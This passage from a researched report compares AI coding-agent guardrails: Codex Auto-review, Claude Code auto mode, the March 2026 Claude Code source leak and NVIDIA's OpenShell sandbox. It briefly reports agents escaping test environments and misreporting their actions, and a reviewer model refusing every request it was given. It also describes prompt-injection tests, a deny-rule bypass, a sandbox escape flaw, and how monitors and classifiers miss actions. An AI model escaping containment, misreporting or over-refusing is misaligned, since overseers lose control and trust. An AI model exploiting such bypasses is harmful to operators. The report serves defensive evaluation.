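| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that succeeded with full access. The test provides little evidence about Claude's auto mode, because attacks on Claude almost never succeeded without it. Most of the gap between the products comes from the agents' own models, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of publishing Codex's reviewer. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and the testers used their own browser connection instead of either company's. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.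 *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) dates the update, which introduced safer review defaults for models with strong hacking skills, to 5 August.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger defeated auto mode and got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts, as The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company regards the mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and operating-system isolation and network access control as the real boundary.

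That reply is consistent with the claim that auto mode is safer than a distracted person, but the two give operators different impressions of how much they can rely on auto mode. Someone who reads only the August announcement might run Claude Code in auto mode without a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues are similarly cautious about Auto-review, which OpenAI's testers also managed to mislead, but a Codex user who turns it on still has the sandbox.

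### What outsiders can check

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Harness source code | Public | Closed |
| Reviewer's instructions | Template and default policy are public | A command prints the rule lists but not the template |
| What operators can change | A company section or a user's own policy | Four rule lists |
| Reviewer model | Closed, on OpenAI's servers | Closed, usually on Anthropic's servers |
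| Data behind the error rates | Private | Private |

Anyone can see in Codex's repository which requests go to the reviewer, what the reviewer reads, and what happens if it fails to respond in time. The repository's history also shows how the policy has changed. With Claude Code, an outsider can print the rules from two versions and compare them, but has to rely on Anthropic's description or on testing for most other details of how the guardrail works.

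Neither arrangement lets an outsider reproduce the published error rates. To check OpenAI's 99.1%, a researcher would need the internal requests from March, the exact policy applied to them, including any OpenAI-only additions, and GPT-5.4 Thinking with the same settings. Of these, the public repository supplies only part of the policy. The model matters as much as the policy, because two models can apply the same rule and reach different decisions. Anthropic's figures can't be reproduced either, but it does give sample sizes, which let outsiders calculate the range around its 17%.

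Attackers can read the rules of both products too, since anyone can install Claude Code and print its rules, but they probably gain little from this. Most people would guess that a coding agent shouldn't send passwords to strangers, and attackers can't tell from the rules where the model will misapply them. To find those mistakes, an attacker has to submit requests to a hosted model, where the vendor can watch. A list of a company's trusted domains would be more useful to an attacker, but in both products the operator keeps that list.

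### Testing the products by using them

Researchers can test a closed product without its source code if they can run it. An early test of auto mode used 128 software-maintenance tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. That figure includes edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review by its classifier.

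In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on the same tasks for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They recorded the traffic between each agent and its reviewer, then compared the reviewer's decisions with an answer key listing what each agent was allowed to change. They later added to each request a sentence stating its limits and resubmitted the same actions.

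| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved after the limits were added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% | 20% to 26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% | 20% |

The table doesn't rank the products reliably, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. The samples are also small, and the decisions vary from run to run. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 Claude Code actions three times with the original requests, the classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

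Most of the mistakes came from missing instructions. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer let it. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer could have known those rules, though a more cautious one could have stopped to ask.

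Stronger reviewer models didn't solve this. Codex missed 77 of the 84 actions with its usual reviewer and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because Opus refused all 197 requests for a second-stage decision, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. With Opus, Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 actions in a separate set of 224, up from 23.

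Stating the limits helped the agents as well as their reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the added sentences, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks whose outcome matched the answer key rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Operators' gains should be smaller, because Yang and colleagues used the answer key to write the sentences. Even so, a firm that uses either product would probably gain more from writing down who owns what than from waiting for a better reviewer.

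Codex's reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. Even with the limits stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk. A company that considers this too lenient could try to reduce the remaining mistakes by telling the reviewer to refuse every poorly authorised action, then rerun saved cases to see whether the new wording works.

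Open code also made part of this research easier. Yang and colleagues rebuilt Qwen Code's reviewer from its public source and ran it with nine models, which let them separate the effect of the model from that of the information it received. Letting the models read tool results didn't reduce misses overall with the original requests, but it cut misses from 9% to 2% once the requests stated their limits. This is some evidence against Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from its classifier, but the test didn't include injected instructions in those results, which are Anthropic's main reason for hiding them.

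*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., October 2026) compared auto mode with other approval systems. The study ran the official Claude Code program with Anthropic's rules, but used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. It therefore tested Anthropic's rules and harness, but not the models that most Claude Code customers use.

On SABER, a benchmark of development tasks with a hidden danger, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% for the same agent without any approval system and 18.6% with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Auto mode's advantage over no approval is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap slightly and the two ran in different harnesses. The agent also safely completed fewer tasks with auto mode (44.0%) than without approval (57.4%).

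The second benchmark contains 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also damages a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% without approval. This is because a reviewer that reads only text can't always tell what a command will do. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on files that the reviewer never sees.

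Wu and colleagues built an alternative called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, reports what changed to a reviewer model, and undoes the command if the model rejects the changes. When they attached Caper to Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, the harm rate on the second benchmark fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. SABER is the fairer test because they designed the second benchmark around the problem Caper solves. On SABER, the rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. They could make the swap without access to Claude Code's source because Anthropic lets operators attach their own checks to it.

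Codex was left out even though its reviewer is public. Codex's default sandbox allows changes inside the project without review, so most of the harmful commands in these benchmarks would never have reached the reviewer.

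## The Claude Code leak of March 2026: guardrail code made public by accident

Anthropic kept Claude Code's harness closed, unlike OpenAI, which chose to publish Codex's. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code's harness public through a debugging file in version 2.1.88, which exposed about 512,000 lines of code in 1,906 files. According to VentureBeat, the exposed code included the complete permission system, which decides whether the agent may take an action, and every check on shell commands.

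The leak works as a natural experiment because it lets researchers compare conditions before and after an event they did not control. Vendors who publish guardrails on purpose may do so because their code is already in good shape, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of publication. Anthropic had no chance to clean up its code first. The comparison is still rough, because Anthropic shipped more than a dozen versions of Claude Code that month, AI was making flaws easier to find in all kinds of software, and the news attracted readers who would have ignored a routine release. The leak also gave outsiders no licence to use the code, and only Anthropic could ship fixes to its customers.

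### How the code got out and why copies persist

Before releasing a program like Claude Code, developers usually run it through a tool that strips out comments and shortens names, which makes the code tedious to read. A source map reverses this process so that developers can trace errors back to the original code. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* explains that Anthropic's build tool creates source maps by default and that the package's settings failed to exclude them. The map pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's own cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found the leak and posted about it on X. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code's source had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

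Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). It withdrew the version and sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice. GitHub applied the notice to about 8,100 repositories before Anthropic narrowed it to one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Anthropic told VentureBeat that the notice reached further than intended because the repository it named belonged to a network of copies connected to Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository.

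By then the notice could do little. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 copies on GitHub. Programmers also used AI to rewrite the program in other languages, and a copyright claim over the original code may not cover those rewrites. Even the claim over the original may be weak, because Anthropic has said that AI wrote 90% of Claude Code and, as the research firm Gartner pointed out, US copyright law requires a human author.

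In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026), Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium compared the leaked code to an "operational blueprint". The leak did not include the weights of Anthropic's models, their training data, or customers' data and credentials. Readers could study the code around auto mode's classifier, for example, but they had to send requests to the hosted model to see what it would decide.

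### What readers learned about permissions

Claude Code ran 23 shell checks in sequence, which took up about 2,500 lines of code, and each of its more than 40 tools had its own permission checks. The comments were more revealing than the code. In them, Anthropic's developers noted that the components that interpret shell commands handled some unusual input differently, and warned that some checks could approve a command early and skip the rest, a pattern that had been exploitable in the past. Developers write such notes to keep colleagues from repeating a mistake, but an attacker can use them to decide where to look, which breaks Anderson's assumption that everyone searches at random.

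Other people studied the design without looking for vulnerabilities. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, calls Claude Code's three-layer permission system the most elegant safety design it examined. According to the study, when an agent works in the background and cannot ask the user, Claude Code refuses any action that would have needed approval. The system also counts refusals during a session and goes back to asking the user after a certain number. Both details would be useful to a company that leaves agents running overnight.

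An operator could have learned some of the design without the leak. Anthropic documented that deny rules, which list forbidden actions, take precedence over rules that ask or allow. It also documented that Claude Code loads a project's instruction file at the start of each session, according to VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains*. Anthropic's sandbox tool is also open source (Willison, 2026).

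| Part of the guardrails | How an operator could learn about it without the leak |
|---|---|
| Order of deny, ask and allow rules | Documentation |
| Automatic loading of project instructions | Documentation |
| How the sandbox limits files and network access | Anthropic's open-source sandbox tool |
| The sequence of checks on a shell command | Partly, by taking the shipped program apart |
| Cases where the deny rules failed | Only by testing for them |
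| Weaknesses noted in developers' comments | No way to learn this |

Operators could learn from the documentation what the rules were supposed to do, but they needed the source code or a lot of testing to find out where the rules fell short.

### The deny-rule flaw and its repair

On 2 April, two days after the leak, the security company Adversa AI published *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026). It reported that, because of a limit Anthropic had set to improve speed, some commands bypassed the operator's deny rules and triggered an approval request to the user instead of being blocked.

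Companies that want an absolute ban have to rely on fixed rules like these, so the flaw was in the layer that operators had most reason to trust. Approval requests are a poor substitute for a ban, since users approved 93% of them by Anthropic's count that March.

The flaw was serious, but Adversa AI, which sells security testing, probably overstates it in places. Its post says no warning appeared, but its own test shows Claude Code asking for approval and telling the user it could not fully check the command. The request did not mention the deny rule, so a user could still have approved something the company had banned. The post also warns that unattended systems might approve such requests automatically. *Harness Engineering* found that background agents refuse them, though the two sources may be describing different settings. In Adversa AI's tests, Claude itself refused to run some obviously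 malicious commands.

The leaked code contained a newer component that applied deny rules correctly in these cases, but Anthropic had not enabled it in the public version. Customers who read the documentation and configured the rules properly had no way of knowing it existed.

The date of Anthropic's fix is less certain. Notebookcheck's *Claude Code leak* and other press reports name version 2.1.90, and Adversa AI added a note on 4 April that this version had "seemingly fixed" the problem. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates the version to 1 April and lists a fix for "deny-rule degradation". But the phrase appears in an item about PowerShell, a command language used mainly on Windows, while the flaw Adversa AI reported was in the code for Bash, which is more common on Mac and Linux. The changelog doesn't mention a fix to Bash deny rules until version 2.1.98 on 9 April, and that entry doesn't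 clearly match the reported flaw either. Anthropic may have fixed the code for both languages in 2.1.90 and mentioned only one.

If 2.1.90 contained the fix, Anthropic released it a day after the leak and a day before Adversa AI's post. That would fit a private warning, but Adversa AI doesn't say when it gave one, so the time from report to fix is unknown. The post originally advised readers on what to do until Anthropic deployed a fix. If the fix came only in 2.1.98, attackers had a week to use the published details. In either case, some customers were exposed for longer, because copies installed through the package managers Homebrew and WinGet don't update automatically.

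### Did the leak lead to the discovery?

Adversa AI says it found the flaw within hours of the source becoming public, with help from an AI agent. It probably worked from the leaked code, because its post quotes a developer's comment that the stripped-down program would not normally contain. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) also reports that researchers found the limit by examining the leaked source. Phoenix Security credits the leak for its findings too. Its *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* reports three further flaws, which could expose a company's credentials in automated builds, according to BeyondMachines.

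So the leak very probably led to the discovery that week. It is less clear whether the flaw would otherwise have stayed hidden for long. Anyone who installed Claude Code already had the program in its stripped-down form, and VentureBeat notes that all its text messages could be extracted. One of those messages was the request stating that a command was too complex to check fully. A tester who saw it could have tried a few commands to find out what happened to the deny rules in that case.

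Outsiders had also been finding flaws in Claude Code for months without the leaked source:

- In August 2025, Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate received credit for a serious flaw listed in OSV's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025).
- Later that year, RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported another, which appears in the vulnerability database of GitLab.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) credits a researcher who reported a flaw in the command checks through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Its entry dates from February 2026.
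- Check Point Research found that opening an untrusted project could expose a developer's Anthropic access keys, and worked with Anthropic on the repairs.

Open code did not guarantee quick discovery either. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* describes a flaw that let an agent reach network addresses the sandbox should have blocked. The flaw lasted more than five months, from 20 October 2025 until 27 March 2026. The sandbox tool is open source, so outsiders could study it without a leak, but Anthropic says it had fixed the flaw before researchers reported it. Customers received the fix in version 2.1.88, the same version that leaked the rest of the code.

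On 9 April, version 2.1.98 corrected at least six cases in which a Bash command could escape a permission check, whereas the four releases between 26 and 29 March list hardly any. The leak may have brought in new reports or prompted Anthropic to review its own code, but Anthropic's changelog doesn't say who found the flaws, and a few days in March are too short a baseline to show that the leak led to more fixes. Permission fixes also continued long after attention to the leak had faded. Classmethod (2026) lists numerous improvements to the permission checks in a single release in July.

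Anthropic's records of incoming reports could help separate the effect of readable code from the effect of publicity. Publicity should have increased reports about both the sandbox and the permission system. The leak itself should have mattered mainly for the permission system, because the sandbox was already open and most of the permission system was not. As a hypothetical example, if monthly reports rose from two to six for the sandbox and from four to 20 for permissions, publicity and better AI tools would account for roughly a threefold increase, and the remaining factor of about 1.7 could be due to the leak. This assumes that publicity affected both parts equally, which Codex's reports over the same weeks could help to check.

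Researchers could also run a direct test by giving some teams the stripped-down program and others the original source, and timing how long each took to find the same known flaws. The ratio of the two times would estimate λ, Anderson's measure of how much harder flaws are to find in closed code. AI agents could repeat the test cheaply, provided their training data ended before the leak, since newer models may have been trained on descriptions of the flaws. The ratio may be smaller than it was when Anderson wrote, because models can help people understand code without comments or meaningful names.

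Adversa AI's own records would settle the narrower question of whether the leaked source led its staff to the flaw. If they had noticed the odd approval request before 31 March, the source would only have helped them explain it.

### Harms that didn't depend on the guardrail code

Criminals were quicker to exploit the publicity than the code. Within 24 hours of the leak, they had set up GitHub pages that claimed to offer the leaked Claude Code, and some of these pages appeared near the top of Google's results. The downloads installed Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related keywords created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two distributed malware.

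The campaign had begun in February, and its operators had used the names of more than 25 software brands to deliver the same malware. They relied on people searching for Claude Code and didn't need to understand how it worked. Publishing the source officially would have removed the appeal of a "leaked" copy, but it would not have stopped fake downloads altogether, because the group also impersonated open-source programs such as the 3D-printing tool OrcaSlicer.

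Shortly before the leak, in an unrelated incident, attackers had put malicious versions of axios, a widely used software library, on the registry that distributes Claude Code. VentureBeat warned that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code from that registry during a window of about three hours might also have received the malware.

A later attack on Claude Code's users also had a cause other than the leak. On 29 October, the company behind the Cursor code editor announced in its *Security notice* that a malicious version of the Claude Code extension had appeared in its marketplace, affecting at most 5,000 users. Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* traces the attack to a credential exposed by a supplier, Fireworks AI. The attack exploited people's trust in an official-looking download, and knowing the permission rules would not have helped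 the attackers.

### What attackers and operators gained

VentureBeat overstates the leak's effect when it argues that the readable source eliminated the research an attacker has to do. An attacker still has to understand half a million lines of code and test ideas against a model that may refuse. But the comments about past weaknesses would save meaningful time, and an attacker can study them without sending Anthropic any requests. Jun Zhou of Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, described three kinds of attack that he considered practical now that anyone could follow the implementation.

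Adversa AI draws nearly the opposite lesson, that secrecy had hidden a flaw from operators. The flaw mainly affected customers who had tried to protect themselves by writing deny rules. Their rules worked in simple tests and, according to the documentation, took precedence. An independent reader of the source could have warned them earlier, and might also have asked why the safer component was switched off.

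The two arguments are compatible, but the deny-rule case supports Adversa AI's more. A deny rule resembles the invoice firm's supplier check, because once the code is correct, reading it doesn't help an attacker run a forbidden command. Attackers could benefit from the source only until Anthropic repaired the flaw, and the repair still protects customers. This is less reassuring for the shell checks as a whole, which may contain many more flaws because there are 23 of them and several components interpret commands differently. Each new version can also add flaws.

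The leak was also a bad way to make guardrail code public. Anthropic couldn't fix the weaknesses described in its developers' notes before strangers read them, and Adversa AI published a detailed account of one flaw before it could tell readers that a fix was available. A vendor that planned to publish could have hired outside reviewers first and asked researchers to report flaws privately. Attackers would have learned less from the first release, and the same researchers could still have examined the deny rules.

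As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation of an attack that used the deny-rule flaw or anything else from the leaked guardrail code. That is mildly encouraging after eight months, given how many people had copies, but it is weak evidence that no such attack happened. A company that discovers a stolen password often can't tell how the thief got it. According to Adversa AI, Claude Code kept no log entry when a command escaped a deny rule, so a victim might have had no trace of the attack to find.

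On 17 April, Anthropic began shipping Claude Code as a compiled program instead of a JavaScript one, which generally makes it harder to inspect. Anthropic's changelog gives no reason. The copies on GitHub still show how permissions worked in March, but to find out whether the current version has a similar flaw, operators have to test it or rely on Anthropic.

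## NVIDIA's OpenShell and the Open Secure AI Alliance: published limits on what an agent can reach

Operators can also limit an agent from outside, so they depend less on the permission checks inside it. In March 2026, NVIDIA released free software for this purpose, along with a default list of the addresses an agent may contact.

### OpenClaw and the worries about it

OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that runs all day as a personal assistant. NVIDIA calls agents of this kind "claws". They remember earlier sessions, write code to give themselves new abilities, start other agents to share the work, and keep running after the user closes the laptop. They also install "skills", add-ons that other people have written.

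In its launch post, NVIDIA argued that such an agent is far riskier than a chatbot because it holds live credentials and can run commands. A prompt injection could leak those credentials. A skill is an unreviewed program, and an agent that starts another may pass on unintended permissions. NVIDIA also argued that existing designs forced operators to give something up. An agent without access to tools can't finish its work, one that constantly asks for approval has to be supervised, and one with full access has to enforce its own limits.

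NVIDIA responded with a set of tools, announced on 16 March, according to AI News (2026). NemoClaw installs OpenClaw with guardrails in a single command and can run it on NVIDIA's own open language models. OpenShell enforces the limits and can also run Claude Code or Codex unmodified. NemoClaw and OpenShell have the same permissive licence as gpt-oss-safeguard. Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, describes the controls as "structurally enforced rather than behaviorally requested".

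### How OpenShell handles a request

Suppose the invoice firm runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell, and a malicious invoice prompts the agent to send the firm's customer list to a stranger's server.

1. The agent works in a sandbox, where it can change files in its own working folders and read some system folders. The core of the operating system enforces these limits, which also apply to any program the agent writes or starts.
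2. When the agent tries to connect to the stranger's server, the request goes to a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox. The supervisor contains the policy engine, which compares the request with the firm's policy.
3. The policy has no entry for that server, so OpenShell blocks the connection and logs the attempt.
4. The operator sees the address and the program that tried to reach it, and can approve or deny the request. An approval lasts for the session.

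The customer list stays inside the firm unless someone approves the request, even if the invoice has fooled the model. The log records every decision to allow or deny a request, so the firm can later see what the agent tried to do.

NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent* (2026) explains that each rule in the policy names an address, a port, a program, a type of request and a path on the server. OpenShell checks the program's location and cryptographic fingerprint, so malware can't get a trusted program's permissions by copying its name. For some kinds of traffic, the supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and adds them to a request only after the request passes these checks, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*.

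A privacy router decides which language model receives the agent's text. It sends sensitive text to models running on the operator's own machine, and uses outside models such as Claude or GPT only when the policy allows. If the router has to recognise sensitive text by its content, it will make mistakes much as a classifier does. The check on addresses avoids this problem because it only tests whether an address matches a rule.

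The approval step is probably the weakest part of this design. An agent that hits a limit can argue for a policy change, and the operator decides. Operators may approve unfamiliar addresses as readily as Claude Code's users approve commands. However, OpenShell blocks a request that exceeds the policy until the operator approves it, so the request stays blocked if nobody is watching.

### Reading and narrowing the default policy

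NemoClaw's default policy is a text file in a public repository, and NVIDIA's *Network Policies* explains each entry. An early version of *Network Policies* allowed considerably more. In this comparison, "write" means a program can send data to the address.

| Destination | Early default | Current default |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's model service | Any request from OpenClaw or Claude Code | OpenClaw can list models and use them |
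| ClawHub, a store for skills | Read and write | Read and write |
| OpenClaw's main website | Read and write | Read and write |
| OpenClaw's documentation | Read | Read |
| npm, a registry of software packages | Read, for OpenClaw and npm's own program | Read, for OpenClaw's plugin installer |
| GitHub | Read, write and delete, for two programs | Blocked unless the operator adds it |
| Telegram | Read and write, for any program | Blocked unless the operator adds it |
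| Anthropic's model service, and Claude Code's usage and error reports | Any request from Claude Code | Blocked unless the operator adds it |

GitHub and Telegram were still on the list on 28 April, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), so NVIDIA removed them later.

These entries are only the baseline. During installation NemoClaw adds one of four sets of further permissions, called tiers:

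- Restricted adds nothing by default.
- Balanced adds package registries, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and web search. NemoClaw uses this tier unless the operator chooses another.
- Open also adds services such as Slack, Telegram, Jira and Outlook.
- Personal lets any program in the sandbox connect to almost any address through the two standard web ports.

NVIDIA warns that under Personal, an agent can send the user's data to any service without an approval prompt, and recommends Personal only for trusted work with trusted data. Personal keeps the limits on files but removes most of the limits on the network.

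According to the notes around the list, the npm entry allows only downloads, but while the wider npm permission is active, as it normally is under Balanced, that permission's looser connection settings apply to the same address. One of the operating system's file restrictions applies only on a "best-effort basis", so operators should check that their version of Linux supports it. Adding a narrower permission doesn't cancel a wider one already in force, so the operator has to remove the wider one first.

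The invoice firm could start from Restricted and add Outlook. The installer lets the operator make an added service read-only, so the agent could read invoices but not send email. The firm would also have to add its bank, and would still need its supplier check to catch payments to the wrong account.

Before removing a baseline entry, operators can run a command that shows which addresses, programs and features the removal would affect. The command won't remove the entry that connects the agent to its model, since the agent can't work without it. After the change, the firm can ask the agent to contact an address that should now be blocked and confirm that the attempt appears in the log.

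For longer policies, OpenShell includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check a policy against an outer limit that the operator has set. Let *P* be the set of all actions the policy permits and *C* the set the operator is willing to permit. The prover tries to show that

P ⊆ C

meaning that every action in *P* is also in *C*. If that is false, it gives an example of an action that is in *P* but outside *C*. Suppose the firm's limit allows only the accounting program to write to the bank, and an employee proposes a rule that lets any program do so. The prover could return "Python writes to the bank" as a counterexample. This is much stronger than testing a few cases, because the proof covers every permission in the prover's model. It doesn't cover flaws in the software that enforces the policy, or an outer limit that is itself too loose.

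### What the policy gives an attacker

Unlike a filter, an address list works without detecting the attack. The attacker's server won't be on the list however he words the email, and he can't change that by reading the list. In Swire's terms, keeping this kind of boundary secret adds little security.

But the list also shows an attacker where data can go. OpenShell can check that data is going to an approved service but may not be able to identify who will receive it there. In April, ColinM-sys (2026) pointed out in *fix(policy): block POST to sentry.io to prevent multi-tenant data exfiltration* that one default destination could have let a compromised agent leak data to an outsider. Anyone, including an attacker, could have seen this in the public file.

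ColinM-sys proposed making the destination read-only, even though Claude Code's crash reports would be lost. The proposal included automated tests that would fail if anyone restored the old permission, and a comment telling later contributors why it was removed. That comment would have accompanied the fix, unlike Claude Code's leaked comments, which described weaknesses Anthropic had yet to fix. A later version of NVIDIA's *Network Policies* lists the destination as read-only, and the current default omits it.

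This repair was much simpler than retraining a classifier. As long as the software works, removing one permission closes that route completely and can't cause new errors elsewhere in the list. An operator can also make the change without waiting for NVIDIA.

Read-only destinations carry a different risk, because an agent can download something harmful from them. Balanced includes npm, where attackers published malicious versions of the axios library in March. The sandbox should limit what such a package can do, but the package could still reach the agent's working files.

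Defaults make the published list more useful to attackers. An automated installation that doesn't specify a tier gets Balanced, so an attacker can plan around that tier and expect the plan to fit many firms. There appears to be no public count of how many operators keep the defaults. A firm that writes its own policy can keep the file private, but the main benefit is that the policy can allow fewer destinations. Removing a risky one protects the firm even if an attacker later reads the file.

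### Flaws in the software

A boundary works only if the code that enforces it is correct, and OpenShell has had serious flaws. vuln.today's *Openshell* lists six from August 2026, with severity scores of 9.9, 9.9, 8.8, 8.5, 6.8 and 5.2 out of 10. One of the two rated 9.9 could have let a program escape the sandbox, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026). The flaw rated 8.5 could have let requests bypass the network policy. A firm would have been exposed to both even if it had carefully narrowed its policy and had proof that the policy stayed within limits.

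When vuln.today listed the six vulnerabilities, it reported no known public exploit code for any of them. The sandbox escape affected versions up to 0.0.33, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026). NVIDIA's current instructions for editing a policy require at least version 0.0.72, so an operator who follows them runs a much later version than the affected ones. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) urged administrators on 26 August to apply updates.

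It is hard to tell whether open code helped anyone find these flaws. NIST's *CVE-2026-65091 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw rated 8.8, lists NVIDIA as its source but does not name who found the flaw. NVIDIA's staff may have found it, or outside researchers may have reported it privately.

Researchers at Oasis Security showed that a malicious web page could alter the model behind a NemoClaw agent, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The flaw was in how NemoClaw set up the model's server, which lay beneath OpenShell's controls, so even a perfect sandbox would not have prevented it. NVIDIA released a fix on 25 August. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), a notice dated 4 May, reports that NVIDIA had fixed earlier NemoClaw flaws that could disclose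 information.

Public code helped operators confirm the August repair. NVIDIA's bulletin listed version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed, so operators couldn't tell from the version number alone whether their copy was safe. But the bulletin also identified the exact code change, and eSecurity Planet advised administrators to check that their copy contained it. Claude Code's customers could not make this check when they wanted to know which release had repaired their deny rules. Checking the published code does not confirm that the program on a machine was built from it, but hardware attestation for OpenClaw agents can help to confirm this.

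### Monitoring from separate hardware

On 28 September, NVIDIA combined OpenShell with a second layer of protection, Sentry, under the name Open Agent Safety Platform. NVIDIA (2026) said it did this because agents at several leading AI laboratories had broken out of their test environments and some had misreported what they did.

Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a processor that handles a server's network traffic separately from the main processor, where the agent runs. In NVIDIA's large Vera Rubin systems, BlueField-4 sits on the only path between the agent and its model. Sentry could therefore cut an agent off from its model even if the agent had escaped the sandbox and taken over the server's main processor. That would have been useful against the flaws of August, when a single mistake in OpenShell could have removed the boundary.

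NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. Operators also need to know how often it misses a dangerous action or stops a harmless one. If Sentry only enforces fixed rules about destinations, these errors should be few and easy to trace. If it also flags behaviour that looks suspicious, operators will need its error rates, as they would for a classifier.

Some parts of the platform are more open than others. OpenShell is open source and can run on processors from other companies, including Intel and Arm. NVIDIA also publishes the platform's overall design as a reference for other companies to follow. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes Sentry as an optional hardware layer but does not say whether its code is public. An operator who wants Sentry has to buy NVIDIA's hardware. Sentry is independent of the agent, but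 an operator who uses it with OpenShell relies on NVIDIA for both layers.

NVIDIA also has an interest in selling that hardware. In October, NVIDIA (2026) promoted its Vera processors for running OpenShell, citing a test in which the cloud company CoreWeave started sandboxes more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading rival processor. One rack could support more than 11,000 agent environments at once. In March, Ashley had asked whether OpenShell was an open standard or a product launch. So far it looks like both, because anyone can use the software but the full platform requires NVIDIA's chips.

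### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA also leads a wider campaign for open AI security. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, three days after signing an industry letter in support of open-weight models with Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, signed the letter over the weekend, but Anthropic had not. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all missing from the Alliance, which started with more than 35 partners, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. By August it had more than 120, including Cisco, IBM, CrowdStrike and OpenClaw.

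The Alliance argues that defenders need to inspect the full agent stack. Its founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, says security depends on permissions, harnesses, guardrails, logs and evaluation as well as on the model. The Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* adds hardware and incident recovery procedures to the list, and calls for all of it to be open to testing and audit. For example, if the invoice firm could read OpenShell's policy but not the supervisor's code, it would know which addresses the policy allows but would have to trust NVIDIA that the supervisor blocks the rest.

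The founding statement's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face. The company tried to investigate with closed AI tools, which refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from a model they control. It is weaker evidence that vendors should publish their guardrails, because the closed tools' vendors could also have reduced the risk of such false positives by giving verified security teams a version with looser filters.

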